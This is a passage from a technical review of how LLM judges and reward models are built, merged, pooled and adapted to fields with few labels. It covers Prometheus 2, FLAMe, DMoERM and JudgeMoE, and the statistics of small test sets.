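Kim and colleagues tested whether averaging any two judges would produce the same gain. They trained pairs of 7-billion-parameter judges on the same format with different random seeds and merged them. Merging two scoring judges lowered the correlation from 0.539 to 0.517, and merging two comparing judges lowered accuracy from 72.6% to 72.2%. The gain therefore depended on combining judges trained on different formats.

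When they varied α, scoring worked best at 0.5 and comparing worked best at 0.3, which puts 70% of the weight on the comparing judge. The researchers suggest that the two formats are similar enough to merge without damage but different enough for each to add something, though they say it remains difficult to explain why merging works.

The merged 7-billion-parameter judge did worse than the other two on HHH Alignment, a set of 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It was right on 74.7% of the pairs, compared with 78.7% for the judge trained only on comparisons and 80.1% (12 more pairs) for the joint one. The loss does not show in the table's average because the merged judge gained about as much on MT-Bench. At 8x7B, the merged judge was the best of the three on HHH Alignment too.

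The merged 7-billion-parameter judge's correlation on FLASK, one of the three scoring benchmarks, is 0.659 in one of the paper's tables but 0.617 in another. The lower figure would reduce the judge's average from 0.624 to 0.610, still far above the 0.485 from joint training.

These correlations measure agreement with GPT-4, which also wrote the training feedback. FLASK also includes human scores. The merged 7-billion-parameter judge had a correlation of 0.545 with those scores, compared with 0.449 for the 13-billion-parameter original and 0.679 for GPT-4, so it closed less than half of the gap between the original and GPT-4.

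Merging requires a training run for each format but leaves only one model to store and run. Prometheus 2 can still only score an answer from 1 to 5 or choose between two answers. Kim and colleagues leave open whether merging in another judge could add a third format, such as ranking five answers at once.

### A hundred tasks in one judge

In *Foundational Autoraters*, Vu, Krishna and colleagues (2024) tested a much broader mixture, with labels from people instead of GPT-4. They collected 5.3 million human judgments from public datasets and turned them into 102 training tasks. They counted each question about a dataset as a separate task, so a dataset with ratings for correctness, coherence and verbosity gives three tasks. More than half of the examples are ordinary comparisons and scores, and the rest are classifications or written evaluations.

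One example pairs a news article about a council's plan to sell a Henry Moore sculpture with a summary that describes the sculpture as a woman sitting on a concrete plinth. The judge has to say whether everything in the summary comes from the article. The right answer is "No", because the article doesn't mention a plinth.

Every task gives the instructions first, then the texts, then the evaluation. The same answer can score high for correctness and low for brevity, so a model that ignored the instructions would often be wrong. Many early critics were trained with one fixed prompt, so they didn't need to use it to judge correctly. The original datasets had little documentation, so the researchers spent three to four hours preparing each one, including time spent asking its creators about unclear points.

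They trained PaLM-2-24B, a Google model whose parameters are not public, on this mixture and called the result FLAMe. They tested FLAMe and two variants on 12 benchmarks, 11 of which were outside the training data. The FLAMe models beat GPT-4, Claude 3 and the other company models in the comparison on 8 of the 12. Broad training therefore carried over to new tasks far better than the early critics' narrow training. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2026) also reports that a broad mixture improved results on unseen evaluation tasks.

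Testing whether a shared judge loses accuracy by covering many uses requires comparing it with a judge of the same size that has more training for one use. Beating GPT-4 isn't enough, because GPT-4 is a different model. Vu and colleagues made such a specialized judge by training FLAMe for only 50 more steps on four sets of human preferences about chat, reasoning and safety. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 86.0% to 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o.

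The general version was therefore at least 1.8 points below what a model of its size can reach on this benchmark. Just 50 more training steps closed that gap, so the model already had the capacity, but the original training mixture hadn't given this use enough weight. RewardBench accuracy alone can't show whether the extra training made the model worse at the other tasks.

The researchers also adjusted how much of each dataset went into the training mixture. They gave a partly trained model a short extra run on each dataset, then set the proportions according to how each run affected the different parts of RewardBench. A fresh model trained on the new mixture scored 87.0% on RewardBench with about 4% as many training examples as FLAMe. This score is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same benchmark to choose the proportions. But it suggests that the effects of a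 poor mixture can be mistaken for a limit on what one judge can learn.

### One image judge for six tasks

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) tests sharing directly by comparing one judge with specialists that start from the same base model, the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-30B. In each of six tasks, the judge gives one of two possible verdicts on a single image. Three tasks, from the AGIN benchmark, cover whether an AI-generated image looks natural, has good technical quality and makes logical sense. The SeeTRUE and ImageReward tasks cover whether an image matches a text, and the UnsafeBench task covers whether an image is safe.

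They trained the six specialists and the shared judge first with supervised fine-tuning and then, in separate runs, with GRPO and the same kind of reward as LLaVA-Critic-R1. The table gives macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two possible verdicts so that a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common one.

| Judge | Natural | Technical | Logical | SeeTRUE | ImageReward | Unsafe | Average |
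|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.0 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 80.0 | 55.1 | 72.8 | 67.3 |
| Supervised, six specialists | 78.6 | 77.0 | 78.1 | 80.4 | 65.0 | 90.3 | 78.2 |
| Supervised, one shared | 81.8 | 81.2 | 81.3 | 82.3 | 63.3 | 89.5 | 79.9 |
| GRPO, six specialists | 80.5 | 80.8 | 82.7 | 83.4 | 65.1 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| GRPO, one shared | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 83.7 | 65.0 | 85.2 | 79.7 |

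With supervised training, the shared judge did better than the specialists on four of the six tasks. The largest gains, of 3 to 4 points, were on the three AGIN tasks. These have exactly the same number of images, so they probably use the same pictures with different questions, which would let the shared judge learn from three labels per picture instead of one. If the researchers split the pictures into training and test sets differently for each question, the shared judge may also have trained on some test pictures under another question, which would exaggerate the gain.

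With GRPO, sharing made almost no difference on average. Wu and colleagues write that their shared GRPO judge has the best overall performance, but its average is slightly below those of the GRPO specialists and the shared supervised judge. Still, one judge did almost as well as six, so its size was enough for all of these tasks. At two bytes per parameter, six separate models of 30 billion parameters would take about 360 gigabytes to store, while one takes about 60.

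Safety was the only task on which sharing a judge noticeably lowered performance with both training methods, by 0.8 points with supervised training and 1.7 with GRPO. Interference could explain the drop, but it is small for a test of about 2,000 images and may be partly due to chance.

The two shared judges differed much more when Wu and colleagues changed the format. The judges had been trained on one image at a time, but a new test, MJ-Bench, required them to choose between two. On safety, macro-F1 was 73.1 for the untrained model, 49.4 for the supervised judge and 82.2 for the GRPO judge. On matching images to text, the figures were 59.4, 55.8 and 60.6. The supervised judge scored below the untrained model despite training on six tasks, because all six had the same format. Training on varied subjects and criteria doesn't seem to make up for using a single format.

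Wu and colleagues say reinforcement learning taught the judges the underlying criteria. But the GRPO judges also reasoned before answering, while the supervised judges answered in one word, and that reasoning may have helped them work out what an unfamiliar prompt asks for. Training a supervised judge on written reasoning would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. Testing a single-task GRPO judge on MJ-Bench would show whether the multi-task training mattered.

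On the original six tasks, the judge that reasoned before answering did no better on average than the shared judge, which replied with one word. This fits *Reasoning Is Not Free*, which found that explicit reasoning helped judges substantially in mathematics and coding, where they have to check steps, but helped little or even did harm in simpler evaluations. Reasoning also cost much more to run. A user may therefore prefer the one-word judge for a fixed set of simple image tasks, and the reasoning judge if the formats change.

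### Splitting the data among adapters

A developer can keep tasks separate without a full model for each by storing one base model and adding a small LoRA adapter per task. However, *Share the Judge, Learn the Deferral* (July 2026) found that, on 99,952 examples, splitting the data among eight LoRA judges lowered performance by 10.05 points. A single adapter with as many stored parameters as the eight combined did not show this loss.

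Sharing worked better here, contrary to the trade-off argument. Both designs stored the same total number of parameters, but an even split of the examples would leave each of the eight separate judges only about 12,500. The result therefore suggests that the problem was a shortage of data for the separate judges rather than a lack of capacity in the shared one.

However, adapters that take up the same storage can differ in how many parameters they use on each case. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, eight adapters of rank 8 hold 524,288 parameters in total, the same as one adapter of rank 64. Only one of the eight is active on any given case, so 65,536 parameters are in use, while the large adapter uses all 524,288. This difference could explain some of the large adapter's advantage. A shared adapter the same size as one of the eight would be a stricter control.

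A developer who wants specialists can avoid much of the data problem by training one adapter on the whole dataset and starting all eight specialists from copies of it. Each specialist then needs its own share of the data only to learn what is particular to its task. This also helps explain the specialists' loss in performance. If the shared start removes most of it, they had lacked general training, and if the loss remains, the later separate training is the cause.

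### Sending each case to a specialist

A mixture of experts contains several specialist networks and a gate, or router, that chooses among them. Quan built such a reward model, DMoERM, after finding that mixed training data made a small reward model worse. On role-play, a model trained on three kinds of data, including role-play, scored slightly lower than one trained only on chitchat, which reached 52.4%. Mixing only two kinds of data usually hurt performance less.

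DMoERM works in two layers. To score a chatbot's reply in a role-play conversation, the router, a small model trained in advance, first assigns the conversation to one of five categories: role-play, chitchat, text creation, objective knowledge questions, and subjective knowledge questions. The role-play model then applies six LoRA adapters, each trained on one quality, such as empathy or conversational sense. A small network combines the adapters' internal outputs into one score. It uses the internal outputs instead of six finished scores because the internal outputs may contain information about how the qualities relate to one another.

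Quan started with a general reward model and trained it further on 60% of the human preferences for a category. Quan then trained the adapters on top of this model to judge single qualities, using labels from Baidu's Ernie Bot. Finally, Quan trained the combining network on the remaining 40% of the preferences while keeping everything else fixed.

Accuracy on role-play rose from 56% after the first stage to 68% after the last. Across the five categories, DMoERM beat the other methods by 6 to 8 points, including an ordinary reward model and three ways of combining five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Prompted GPT-4 also did worse than DMoERM.

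Separation alone doesn't explain the gain, because only DMoERM had Ernie Bot's labels for single qualities in addition to the human preferences that all the trained methods used. Splitting the judgment into qualities helped even without splitting the tasks. When Quan removed the router and trained the quality adapters on all categories together, the result was still better than every method except the full DMoERM.

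This suggests that conflicting qualities are hard to combine into one score, which is a problem for people too. When annotators judged individual qualities before giving an overall preference, their agreement rose by 5 percentage points and their work slowed by only about 10%. Some of the reward model's apparent limits may therefore have been due to noise in its labels.

DMoERM also held up better when another model optimized against it. Quan had a chat model write up to 60,000 answers to a prompt, used each reward model to pick the best, and had a larger reward model assess the pick. As the number of answers grew, quality eventually fell with the other combinations of reward models, because the search found answers they overrated, but there was no sign of this with DMoERM. The test covered only role-play, and the larger reward model may also misjudge some answers.

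The main drawback is the computing time and money required. Training the model for one category took about 80 hours on an A100 GPU, eight times as long as training an ordinary reward model of the same size, so five categories would take about 400 hours. The labels from Ernie Bot cost about $3,000, and labels from ChatGPT would have cost ten times as much. Only one category's model runs on each answer, but it probably needs a separate pass for each of its five or six adapters.

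The evidence is also narrow, because the base model is small and over 98% of the data is Chinese. A larger model might lose less from mixed training and so gain less from separation. Like other reward models, DMoERM doesn't explain its scores.

### Running several judges on every answer

A pool also keeps its judges separate but runs all of them on every answer. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) combines six open chat models of 7 to 12 billion parameters without retraining them. Each model assigns a probability to every possible score instead of choosing one. On a scale from 1 to 3, one judge may give 50% to score 1 and 50% to score 3, while another gives 100% to score 2. Both average 2, but the first judge is far less certain, and JudgeMoE can take that into account.

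A small network acts as the gate. It reads the six sets of probabilities and decides how much weight each judge gets for that answer. The pooled probability of score *k* is proportional to

exp( (1/*T*) Σⱼ αⱼ log *p*ⱼ(*k*) ),

where *p*ⱼ(*k*) is the probability that judge *j* gives to score *k*, the weights αⱼ add up to 1, and *T* controls how strongly the pool favors the leading score. Liu and colleagues set *T* to 0.7, which favors it more strongly than *T* = 1. The final score is the average under the pooled probabilities.

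This formula multiplies probabilities instead of adding them, so it favors scores that all the judges rate as likely, and one confident judge can outweigh the rest. Suppose two judges give a score of 4 a probability of 80% and a score of 5 a probability of 20%, while a third gives 5 a probability of 99.9%. A plain average gives 4 a probability of 53%, but the formula, with equal weights and *T* = 1, gives 5 a probability of 80%. The gate therefore needs to detect when a confident judge is unreliable.

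The main test had ten settings, each pairing a dataset with a scoring scale, and covered summaries, dialogue, reasoning, helpfulness and translation. It used Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of scores. JudgeMoE averaged 0.383, compared with 0.304 for the same six judges with equal weights. The best single judge in each setting averaged 0.341, as did a pool with fixed weights that gave less influence to judges whose errors were large or similar to other judges' errors.

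The advantage over equal weights is clear, but the other two advantages could be due to chance. With six more settings, for a total of 16, JudgeMoE led the best single judge by 0.039 on average and did better in 12. This is a demanding comparison, because a user wouldn't know in advance which single judge would do best. The lead over fixed weights was only 0.025 and remained uncertain. The main benefit may come from weighting the judges sensibly, not from changing the weights for every answer.

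Pooling helps less than the number of judges suggests because the judges make many of the same mistakes. If *m* judges have errors of equal variance σ² and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² ( ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m* ).

Pooling six judges with independent errors would cut the variance by 83%. But the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78, which reduces the cut to about 18%. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would cut the variance by only 22%. In one dialogue setting, the correlation was 0.95, so pooling six judges would cut it by only 4%.

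Prompting the same models in different ways doesn't make their errors less correlated. Liu and colleagues expanded a pool of two models to six judges by giving each model two extra prompts. The correlation between the judges' errors rose from 0.80 to 0.85, and the pool's agreement with people fell slightly.

JudgeMoE did worse than the best single judge on both dialogue settings and on translations scored from 1 to 5. On the translations, its correlation was 0.038, compared with 0.141 for the best single judge. One weak judge, Qwen2.5-7B, seems to have made the combined result worse. The gate already gave it almost no weight, but the correlation rose to 0.165 only when the researchers kept just the best two judges and retrained the gate.

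Adding a good specialist can also make a pool worse. COMET, an automatic metric for translation quality, reached 0.433 by itself on translations scored from 1 to 10. A pool of three language models reached 0.247 without COMET and 0.162 with it. The gate failed to use a judge that was much better than the others, perhaps because COMET's scores were distributed so differently. A specialist this strong is better used alone. Other additions were more successful, including a Skywork reward model that slightly improved scores for helpfulness after the researchers removed some of the other judges.

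A developer can guard against these failures by choosing the design with validation data, which are labeled examples kept out of training. On eight settings where this was possible, always using JudgeMoE gave an average correlation of 0.315, and always using fixed weights gave 0.337. Choosing among a single judge, fixed weights, a smaller pool and JudgeMoE on the validation data gave 0.373, close to the 0.379 that choosing with hindsight would have given.

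However, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that keeping the full panel can be better than dropping weak judges when the goal is a calibrated probability, meaning that answers given a 70% chance of being better are better about 70% of the time. A judge that is often wrong can still add information if labeled examples show how its errors relate to the truth.

The six judges in JudgeMoE total about 53 billion parameters, and every judge must process every answer. A version with three judges did almost as well, averaging 0.366. Users can save the judges' probabilities and try new weights without running the models again, but this requires models that reveal those probabilities. Using only the single score each judge gave lowered the average to 0.263. A pool also produces no explanation of its own. The six judges' explanations may disagree, and none describes how the gate weighted the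 judges.

### Choosing a design

The table compares the costs for six tasks and judges of 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter.

| Design | Storage | Models run per answer | Conditions that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared judge | 14 GB | 1 | Tasks overlap, or each has few labels |
| Merged judge | 14 GB | 1 | Joint training hurts a task that a separate judge does well |
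| One adapter per task | Slightly over 14 GB | 1 | Each task has many labels, or the adapters start from a shared one |
| Six full specialists with a router | 84 GB | 1 | Tasks are easy to tell apart, and accuracy on each justifies the cost |
| Pool of six judges | 84 GB | 6 | Judges make different mistakes, and labels are available to set their weights |

A shared judge is usually the best place to start, because it is cheap to run and lets tasks with few labels benefit from the others. Its training data should include every format users will need, since the image judge trained on six tasks still failed to compare two images. If the judge is weak on one task, changing the training mixture or training briefly on that task costs less than building a specialist.

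If those changes don't help, the developer can train a specialist from the same base model to see whether a model of that size can do the task better. If the specialist does better, the developer can try merging it with the shared judge before paying to store and run both. Merging works only between models of the same architecture. The developer also needs to test the merged judge on each task separately, because the average score of the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 didn't reveal its drop on HHH Alignment.

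Separate specialists make more sense when the router is unlikely to choose the wrong one. A router can easily tell a translation from a photograph, but a question about medical law could go to either a medical or a legal specialist, and the wrong one may do worse than a general judge. A pool avoids this choice by running every judge, which is hard to justify for millions of routine answers but may be reasonable for a small benchmark whose results many people will use.

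## Adapting a judge to a field with few labelled examples

All of these designs need labelled judgments, and in fields such as medicine, law and counselling only experts can supply them. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (Hallmen and André, 2026) studied three courses in which students practise counselling in simulated conversations. Each course had only 53 to 85 expert-rated sessions.

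Many developers in such fields simply prompt a general model. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 43 of 49 studies used general-purpose judges and six used medically specialized ones. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of research on less common languages, reports that automatic judges are most tempting where experts are scarce, but that they may also be least reliable there, and researchers often don't check them properly against human judgments.

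Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can score against their labels. On diagnosis and safety, the healthcare review reports agreement of 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians and 0.47 to 0.71 between judges and physicians. Suppose an expert and a judge each give the right yes-or-no label 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right (81%) or both are wrong (1%), so the judge's measured accuracy is only 82%.

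A developer with few labelled examples has too little data to train or test a judge. The shortage of test labels is harder to get around, because another model can write training labels, but testing against a model's labels can't show whether the judge agrees with experts.

### How many labels a test needs

If a judge is right on a share *p* of *n* labelled cases, the 95% margin of error is about

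1.96 × √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ).

If a judge is 80% accurate on 200 labelled examples, the margin of error is 5.5 percentage points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. A developer who changes the judge and then measures 83% can't tell whether the change improved it.

| Test labels | Margin at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 40 | 12.4 points |
| 60 | 10.1 points |
| 200 | 5.5 points |
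| 700 | 3.0 points |
| 6,150 | 1.0 point |

Testing both judges on the same cases helps a little, because only the cases on which one is right and the other wrong affect the comparison. Suppose there are 20 such cases among the 200, and the new judge is right on 13 and the old one on 7. The new judge's accuracy is then 3 points higher, but 20 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 26% of the time. If the judges kept differing at this rate, reducing the margin of error on the difference to 3 points would take about 420 labelled cases.

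Small tests are especially misleading when a developer uses them to choose among many versions. If ten judges all have a true accuracy of 80% and their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 84% on 200 labels. If the judges were tested on the same cases, their errors would be correlated and the effect smaller, but some of the winner's lead would still be luck. The developer therefore needs some labels that were not used to choose the judge.

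Published tests are often smaller than this. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) checked its judge against people on 60 pairs in each of two subjects, engineering and cooking. Agreement was 78.0% in one and 72.5% in the other. Each figure has a margin of error of 10 to 11 points, so the judge may be equally good at both. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines whether a correction to a judge's confidence carries over from one domain to another, using 40 items in each of eight domains.

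### The risks of training on few labels

A model with many parameters can overfit a small set of labels, meaning it fits them without learning anything that applies to new cases. A formula with 40 adjustable weights can usually match 40 labels exactly, even random ones, and the rank-8 LoRA adapter described earlier has 65,536 parameters for a single weight matrix. Developers limit overfitting by stopping training early, changing fewer parameters or starting from a model that already judges well.

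Training on a narrow field can also cause catastrophic forgetting, where the judge loses abilities it had before. Tests from the same field won't show this loss, so it matters mainly when users later give the judge material from other fields.

Synthetic labels can make up for a shortage of labelled examples, but a judge trained on them also learns the mistakes of the model that produced them. *ECG-LLM* (2025) used a language model to judge answers about electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. An expert who checked a sample agreed with every answer the judge had marked correct, but also accepted nearly half of those it had marked wrong. Overall agreement was 80%. Together, these figures imply that the judge accepted about 60% of the sample and the expert about 80%. A critic trained on such labels would learn to reject good answers, and more labels from the same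 model wouldn't correct this.

A judge can also learn errors from human labels. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) presents PrecepTron, a judge trained on cases that physicians scored. The paper suggests that PrecepTron's generous score in one borderline case may reflect the leniency of the physician whose grading it learned to reproduce.

### Synthetic judgments for charts

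Laskar and colleagues had no human judgments of answers about charts to train on, so they used a stronger model's judgments. GPT-4V and Phi-3 wrote captions and answers for charts from the Chart-to-Text dataset, and Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied 9,725 judgments of them, each with a reason. About half of the judgments were scores and half were comparisons. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters, on these judgments to create ChartJudge-2B.

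The test of ChartJudge used two other chart datasets, OpenCQA and VisText, with answers from different models. GPT-4o and the largest LLaVA-Critic supplied the reference verdicts. Gemini was the teacher in training, so ChartJudge couldn't score well on this test just by copying Gemini's peculiarities. The table shows pairwise accuracy and includes, for comparison, a larger general model that wasn't trained as a judge.

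| Test | Qwen2-VL-2B, before training | ChartJudge-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B, general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCQA, questions about charts | 54.0% | 61.7% | 66.9% |
| VisText, captions on a chart's structure | 27.2% | 64.6% | 57.6% |
| VisText, captions on trends and patterns | 3.0% | 52.3% | 70.0% |
| Captions of molecule images | 80.3% | 49.5% | 90.6% |

What the small model learned from one chart dataset clearly carried over to the other two, but some of the gain came from giving more verdicts in the required format. The share of outputs in that format rose from 78.9% to 95.9% across the tests, and an accuracy of 3% is too low to come from poor judgment alone. Even on OpenCQA, about a fifth of the base model's outputs had the wrong format, so better formatting may also explain part of the smaller gain there.

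Training helped ChartJudge's comparisons much more than its scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, its average distance from the reference score grew from 1.0 to 1.3 on OpenCQA and from 0.9 to 1.3 on captions about trends. It shrank only on captions about structure, from 2.1 to 1.6. Laskar and colleagues suggest that Gemini and the reference judges use the scale differently, which would affect scores more than choices between two answers. Training also made the judge more biased, raising a combined measure of its sensitivity to answer length and position from 63.5% to 79.5%.

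The last row of the table shows the clearest loss of general ability. Before training, the 2-billion-parameter model agreed with GPT-4o on four fifths of 3,000 pairs of molecule captions. After training on charts, its agreement was no better than chance. The researchers propose a short round of training on synthetic judgments for each new field, but they didn't test this on the molecule captions.

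For most users, the larger general model would be the better choice. It did better on two of the three chart tests, kept its ability outside charts and needed no training data. But ChartJudge is almost twice as fast and runs on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory, while the larger model needs 24.

### A few hundred labels and a written discussion

*JudgePanel* tries to get more out of each label by turning it into a long training example. Several large models evaluate two answers independently, and if they disagree, they read one another's arguments and may change their verdicts. If they still disagree, a final judge decides. A smaller model then learns to write out the whole discussion by itself.

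In one example, the question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take four hours. Both answers say 16 hours. One panel member prefers the clearer explanation, another calls a tie because both calculations look reasonable, and the third points out that the shirts dry at the same time, so the correct answer is four hours. The final verdict is a tie because both answers are wrong. The smaller model would have learned much less about the reason for the verdict from the label "tie" alone.

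The researchers trained the main judge, based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, on about 8,500 such discussions and then with reinforcement learning. To adapt it to a new field, they generated discussions for a few hundred more labelled pairs and trained a LoRA adapter on them, which took about five minutes on eight GPUs. They made a separate adapter for each of four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Pairs or items | General judge | With 200–500 field examples |
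|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 620 | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| RewardBench | 2,985 | 91.3% | 93.3% |
| RM-Bench | 3,981 | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| PPE | 16,038 | 45.6% | 46.7% |

The adapters raised scores everywhere, by 1 to 3.5 points, and using more than 500 examples added little. The largest gain, on JudgeBench, is also the least certain, because it amounts to about 22 of 620 pairs and a score from that many pairs has a margin of error of 3.4 points. A hospital with 200 test labels couldn't have reliably detected any of these gains.

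The researchers also simulated these fields with public datasets related to each benchmark, so the fields were not new in the way that law or medicine would be. They used a language model to write wrong answers for datasets that had none. An adapter could therefore learn the kind of question in a benchmark rather than a field's standards.

The number of labels is also an underestimate, because *JudgePanel* keeps only the discussions that end in the correct verdict. In the main training set, about 8,500 of 20,000 labelled pairs passed this filter. At that rate, 200 to 500 usable examples would require roughly 470 to 1,180 labels. The filter discards the cases that the panel gets wrong, which in a specialized field are probably the ones where the judge most needs an expert's help.

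The discussions may not be necessary at this last stage. When the researchers trained the main judge by fine-tuning alone, training on discussions scored higher than training on bare labels, by 1.7 points on RewardBench and 7.5 on RM-Bench. They didn't repeat this comparison for the adapters, and they list training directly on labels as future work.

### One small judge per search topic

Overfitting is harmless if the judge is used only on the narrow task it was fitted to. To compare search engines, researchers need to know which documents are relevant to each test query, or topic. People label only some of the documents, so a new search engine will return many that nobody has judged. In *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025) trained a separate judge for each topic to label those documents.

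Each judge is a LoRA adapter on monoT5, a small model already trained to rank documents. Each adapter learns from 64 to 256 documents that one person labelled for one topic. About an eighth of these are relevant, so the smallest training set has roughly eight relevant documents. The adapter outputs a relevance score but no explanation.

On a 2020 test collection, the adapters agreed with the human labels at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.32 to 0.58 for five prompted language models, including GPT-4o. Gienapp and colleagues measured agreement on the complete set of labels, which may include those used for training, so the real gap could be smaller. The prompted models erred mainly by labelling far more documents relevant than people did.

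The prompted models still ranked the search engines fairly well because they were lenient toward all of them. The adapters were significantly better than the best prompted models in only 5 of 16 comparisons based on each engine's first ten results. On the first fifty results, the adapters were better in all 16. Users would need the adapters to get correct labels, but might not need them just to find the best search engine.

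The base model's earlier training also affected the results. MonoT5 had already been trained on the collection of web passages used in two of the three test sets. On the third, which came from a different source, the adapters found most of the relevant documents, but only 70% to 75% of the documents they labelled relevant were correct.

This method needs few labels per topic but many in total. Gienapp and colleagues recommend 100 to 200 for each topic, so a test with 50 topics needs 5,000 to 10,000. They also warn that an adapter is not valid for any topic other than its own, even a similar one. In medicine, this would mean a separate judge for answers to each question, which makes sense only if many systems will answer it.

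### Correcting a general judge's scores

With very few labels, it may be better to correct the judge's output than to change the judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this, called Bridge. It works with any judge that gives the probability of each verdict, or that the user can run many times to estimate those probabilities.

For a yes-or-no verdict, suppose the judge gives "acceptable" a probability *q*. Bridge first computes *z* = log(*q*/(1 − *q*)). It then predicts that a person would accept the answer with probability

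σ( *z*/β − α ),

where labelled examples determine β and α. A β above 1 tones down an overconfident judge, and a positive α corrects a lenient one. With β = 2 and α = 0.5, a judge's 95% becomes 73%, and its 60% becomes 43%, which turns a weak acceptance into a rejection. The correction has only two parameters here, and five for scores from 1 to 5, so it is much less prone to overfitting than an adapter.

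Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the correction with 20 to 320 human labels for six judges, including GPT-4.1, Prometheus 2 and Selene Mini. Averaged over the judges, the corrected verdicts were more accurate than the raw ones on two datasets, and the corrected probabilities were closer to how often people gave each verdict. However, the labels recorded ordinary users' and annotators' preferences, and the researchers didn't test the method on expert labels in a specialized field.

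In this simple form, the correction can't change the order in which a judge ranks answers, because a higher *q* always gives a higher corrected probability. A judge that prefers a dangerous treatment to a safe one will still prefer it after the correction. Bridge can also include measurable features of the answers, such as length, which can change the order. On both datasets, all six judges gave long answers less credit than people did. But each feature adds a parameter to estimate, so the researchers left these features out of their tests with few labels.

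The method also assumes that the judge and people respond to the same underlying quality and differ only in the ways the formula allows. If a judge misses drug interactions altogether, adjusting its leniency won't make it catch them. Running the method on judges that explain their verdicts also takes a fair amount of computation, since Maia Polo and colleagues sampled 50 outputs for each case.

### Past ratings in the prompt

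The easiest way to use a few labelled examples is to put them in the prompt, but the results are mixed. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a study of monitoring whether chatbots comply with rules, adding five annotated examples per criterion raised agreement by 5 to 12 points for three of four small judges. The fourth judge's overall agreement didn't change, because a 44-point gain on one criterion offset a 30-point loss on another. The test had only 44 cases. In Gienapp and colleagues' tests, eight examples helped some models and hurt others, and Maia Polo and colleagues found that examples in the prompt worked poorly compared with their correction.

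Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, got much better results by choosing the examples differently. Their Specialist method is for judging new translation systems on a fixed set of sentences. For each new translation, it gives the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, other systems' earlier translations of the same sentence, along with the errors a person marked in them and how serious each error was. The judge then marks the errors in the new translation, without any training.

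The researchers used F1 to measure the overlap between the characters the judge marked as errors and those the human rater marked. On a 2023 test set, the Specialist method scored 51.6, while XCOMET, the best earlier metric of this kind, scored 33.5. When the researchers gave the judge examples from other sentences instead, the score fell to 34.7, so most of the benefit came from using examples for the same sentence. Ratings of three earlier systems were enough to beat XCOMET. The method also worked with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

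The judge found errors that were absent from the examples and correctly ignored some phrases that had been wrong in another translation, so it wasn't just copying. A program that marked every phrase a rater had previously marked as an error scored 27.6 on English–German and 36.5 on Chinese–English, compared with 45.7 and 57.5 for the Specialist method.

But the Specialist did learn the habits of a particular rater. When the examples came from different raters than the test labels, its scores dropped to 30.8 and 38.8, about the level at which human raters agreed with one another (34.9 and 38.7). Much of the Specialist's lead therefore comes from predicting what one person will mark, which is useful if that person is the accepted authority but less useful if the aim is to find all the real errors.

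The method suits any field that uses a fixed test to evaluate many systems. A hospital could have a physician rate three chatbots' answers to 200 standard questions, then use those 600 ratings to judge every later chatbot on the same questions. However, Finkelstein and colleagues tested the method only on translation, and it doesn't help judge answers to new questions from patients.

### Labels from neighboring fields

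Hallmen and André studied what happens when a developer uses other people's labels instead. Their three sets of conversations covered tick bites, childhood vaccination and meetings between teachers and parents. Three small open models scored each transcript on qualities such as empathy and structure. One model did this twice, with different questions, making four judges in all. The judges had no access to the experts' ratings. Hallmen and André then trained a simple regression on the judges' 26 scores to predict the expert's overall rating on a scale of 1 to 5. One version also used 28 nonverbal features, such as loudness and how often people smiled.

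The researchers fitted the regression either on the other two sets (110 to 142 sessions) or on part of the same set (42 to 68 sessions). The table shows the average rank correlation with the experts' ratings. The last two rows give the advantage of fitting on the other sets under fairer conditions, the first with equal numbers of training sessions and the second with both regressions tested on the same small groups of sessions.

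| | Judges only | Judges and nonverbal features |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on the other two sets | 0.523 | 0.533 |
| Fitted on the same set | 0.466 | 0.420 |
| Difference | 0.057 | 0.113 |
| Difference with equal training size | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| Difference on the same test groups | 0.006 | 0.065 |

Hallmen and André report the surprising result that labels from other kinds of conversation work better than labels from the same kind. They emphasize the difference of 0.113, but with the judges alone it nearly disappears when both regressions are tested on the same groups.

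The likely reason is how they tested the regression fitted on the same set. They split the sessions into five groups, predicted each group with a regression fitted on the other four, and then ranked all the predictions together. This can artificially lower the correlation. Suppose four sessions have ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a useless formula predicts each rating as the average of the other three. The predictions are 4, 3.67, 3.33 and 3, the reverse of the correct order, because leaving out a high rating lowers the average of the rest. Comparing sessions only within a group avoids the problem.

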